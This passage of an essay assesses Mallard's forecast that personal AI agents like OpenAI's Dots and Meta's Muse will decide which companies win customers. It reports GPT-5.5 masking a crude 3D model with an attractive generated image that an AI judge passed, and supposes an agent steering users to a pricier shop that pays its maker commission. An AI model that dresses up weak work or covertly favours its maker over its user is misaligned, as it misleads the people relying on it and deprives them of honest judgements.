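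So far the forecast is failing. Employment has barely declined in seven years, and the small online jobs that were supposed to replace it are disappearing faster. A severe AI shock could still reduce the number of employees, but Mallard would also need to explain why companies would buy the remaining human work by the task.

### Assistants between companies and customers

This forecast depends on assistants that can act for their users, enough users for companies to care, and software that acts in the user's interest. The first two have arrived quickly. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December. *Fortune* reported that month, in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, all without waiting for a request. Dots are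 very close to the assistant Mallard described in 2018.

In October, the broadcaster CNA reported that, according to Mark Zuckerberg, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's rival agent, in a month and a half. That is enough to interest large retailers. But setting up an account is a much smaller step than letting software choose an insurer, and the figure doesn't show how many people use Muse to buy anything.

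Mallard also expects the assistant to drop a company that disappoints, which requires it to recognise poor work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to decide whether clients would accept the projects in the Remote Labor Index. It passed 17.9% of those by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, although the 3D model it was meant to show was crude. A judge has to open the model to notice this, so an assistant that checked only the picture would recommend the same supplier again.

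Everyday purchases are easier to judge than an architect's files, and newer models may be better at judging. An assistant can compare two electricity tariffs or notice that a parcel is late. The book's prediction is reasonable for such purchases, and companies that rely on customers not bothering to switch have reason to worry.

The forecast is weakest where it assumes that the assistant will be loyal to its user. Mallard writes that companies will have to win over the assistant, but they may find it easier to pay the company that makes it. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so the businesses that want to reach Muse's users are also Meta's customers. If someone asks an agent for a dishwasher, one shop might sell a suitable model for €480, while another sells it for €510 and pays the agent's maker €25 for each sale. The agent could recommend the second shop, and because the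 recommendation looks sensible, the user may never learn about the cheaper one. The maker could take these commissions even if users pay for a subscription.

Competition offers some protection. Bunel told the National Assembly that rivals were only two or three months behind the best AI models and that many people moved between ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. But a personal agent is harder to leave than a chatbot once it has access to someone's email and shopping accounts and has learned their preferences.

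Mallard deserves credit for describing this kind of product eight years early. His larger claim, that the assistant's judgement will decide which companies survive, is still unproven, and he seems too confident that the assistant will judge in the customer's interest.
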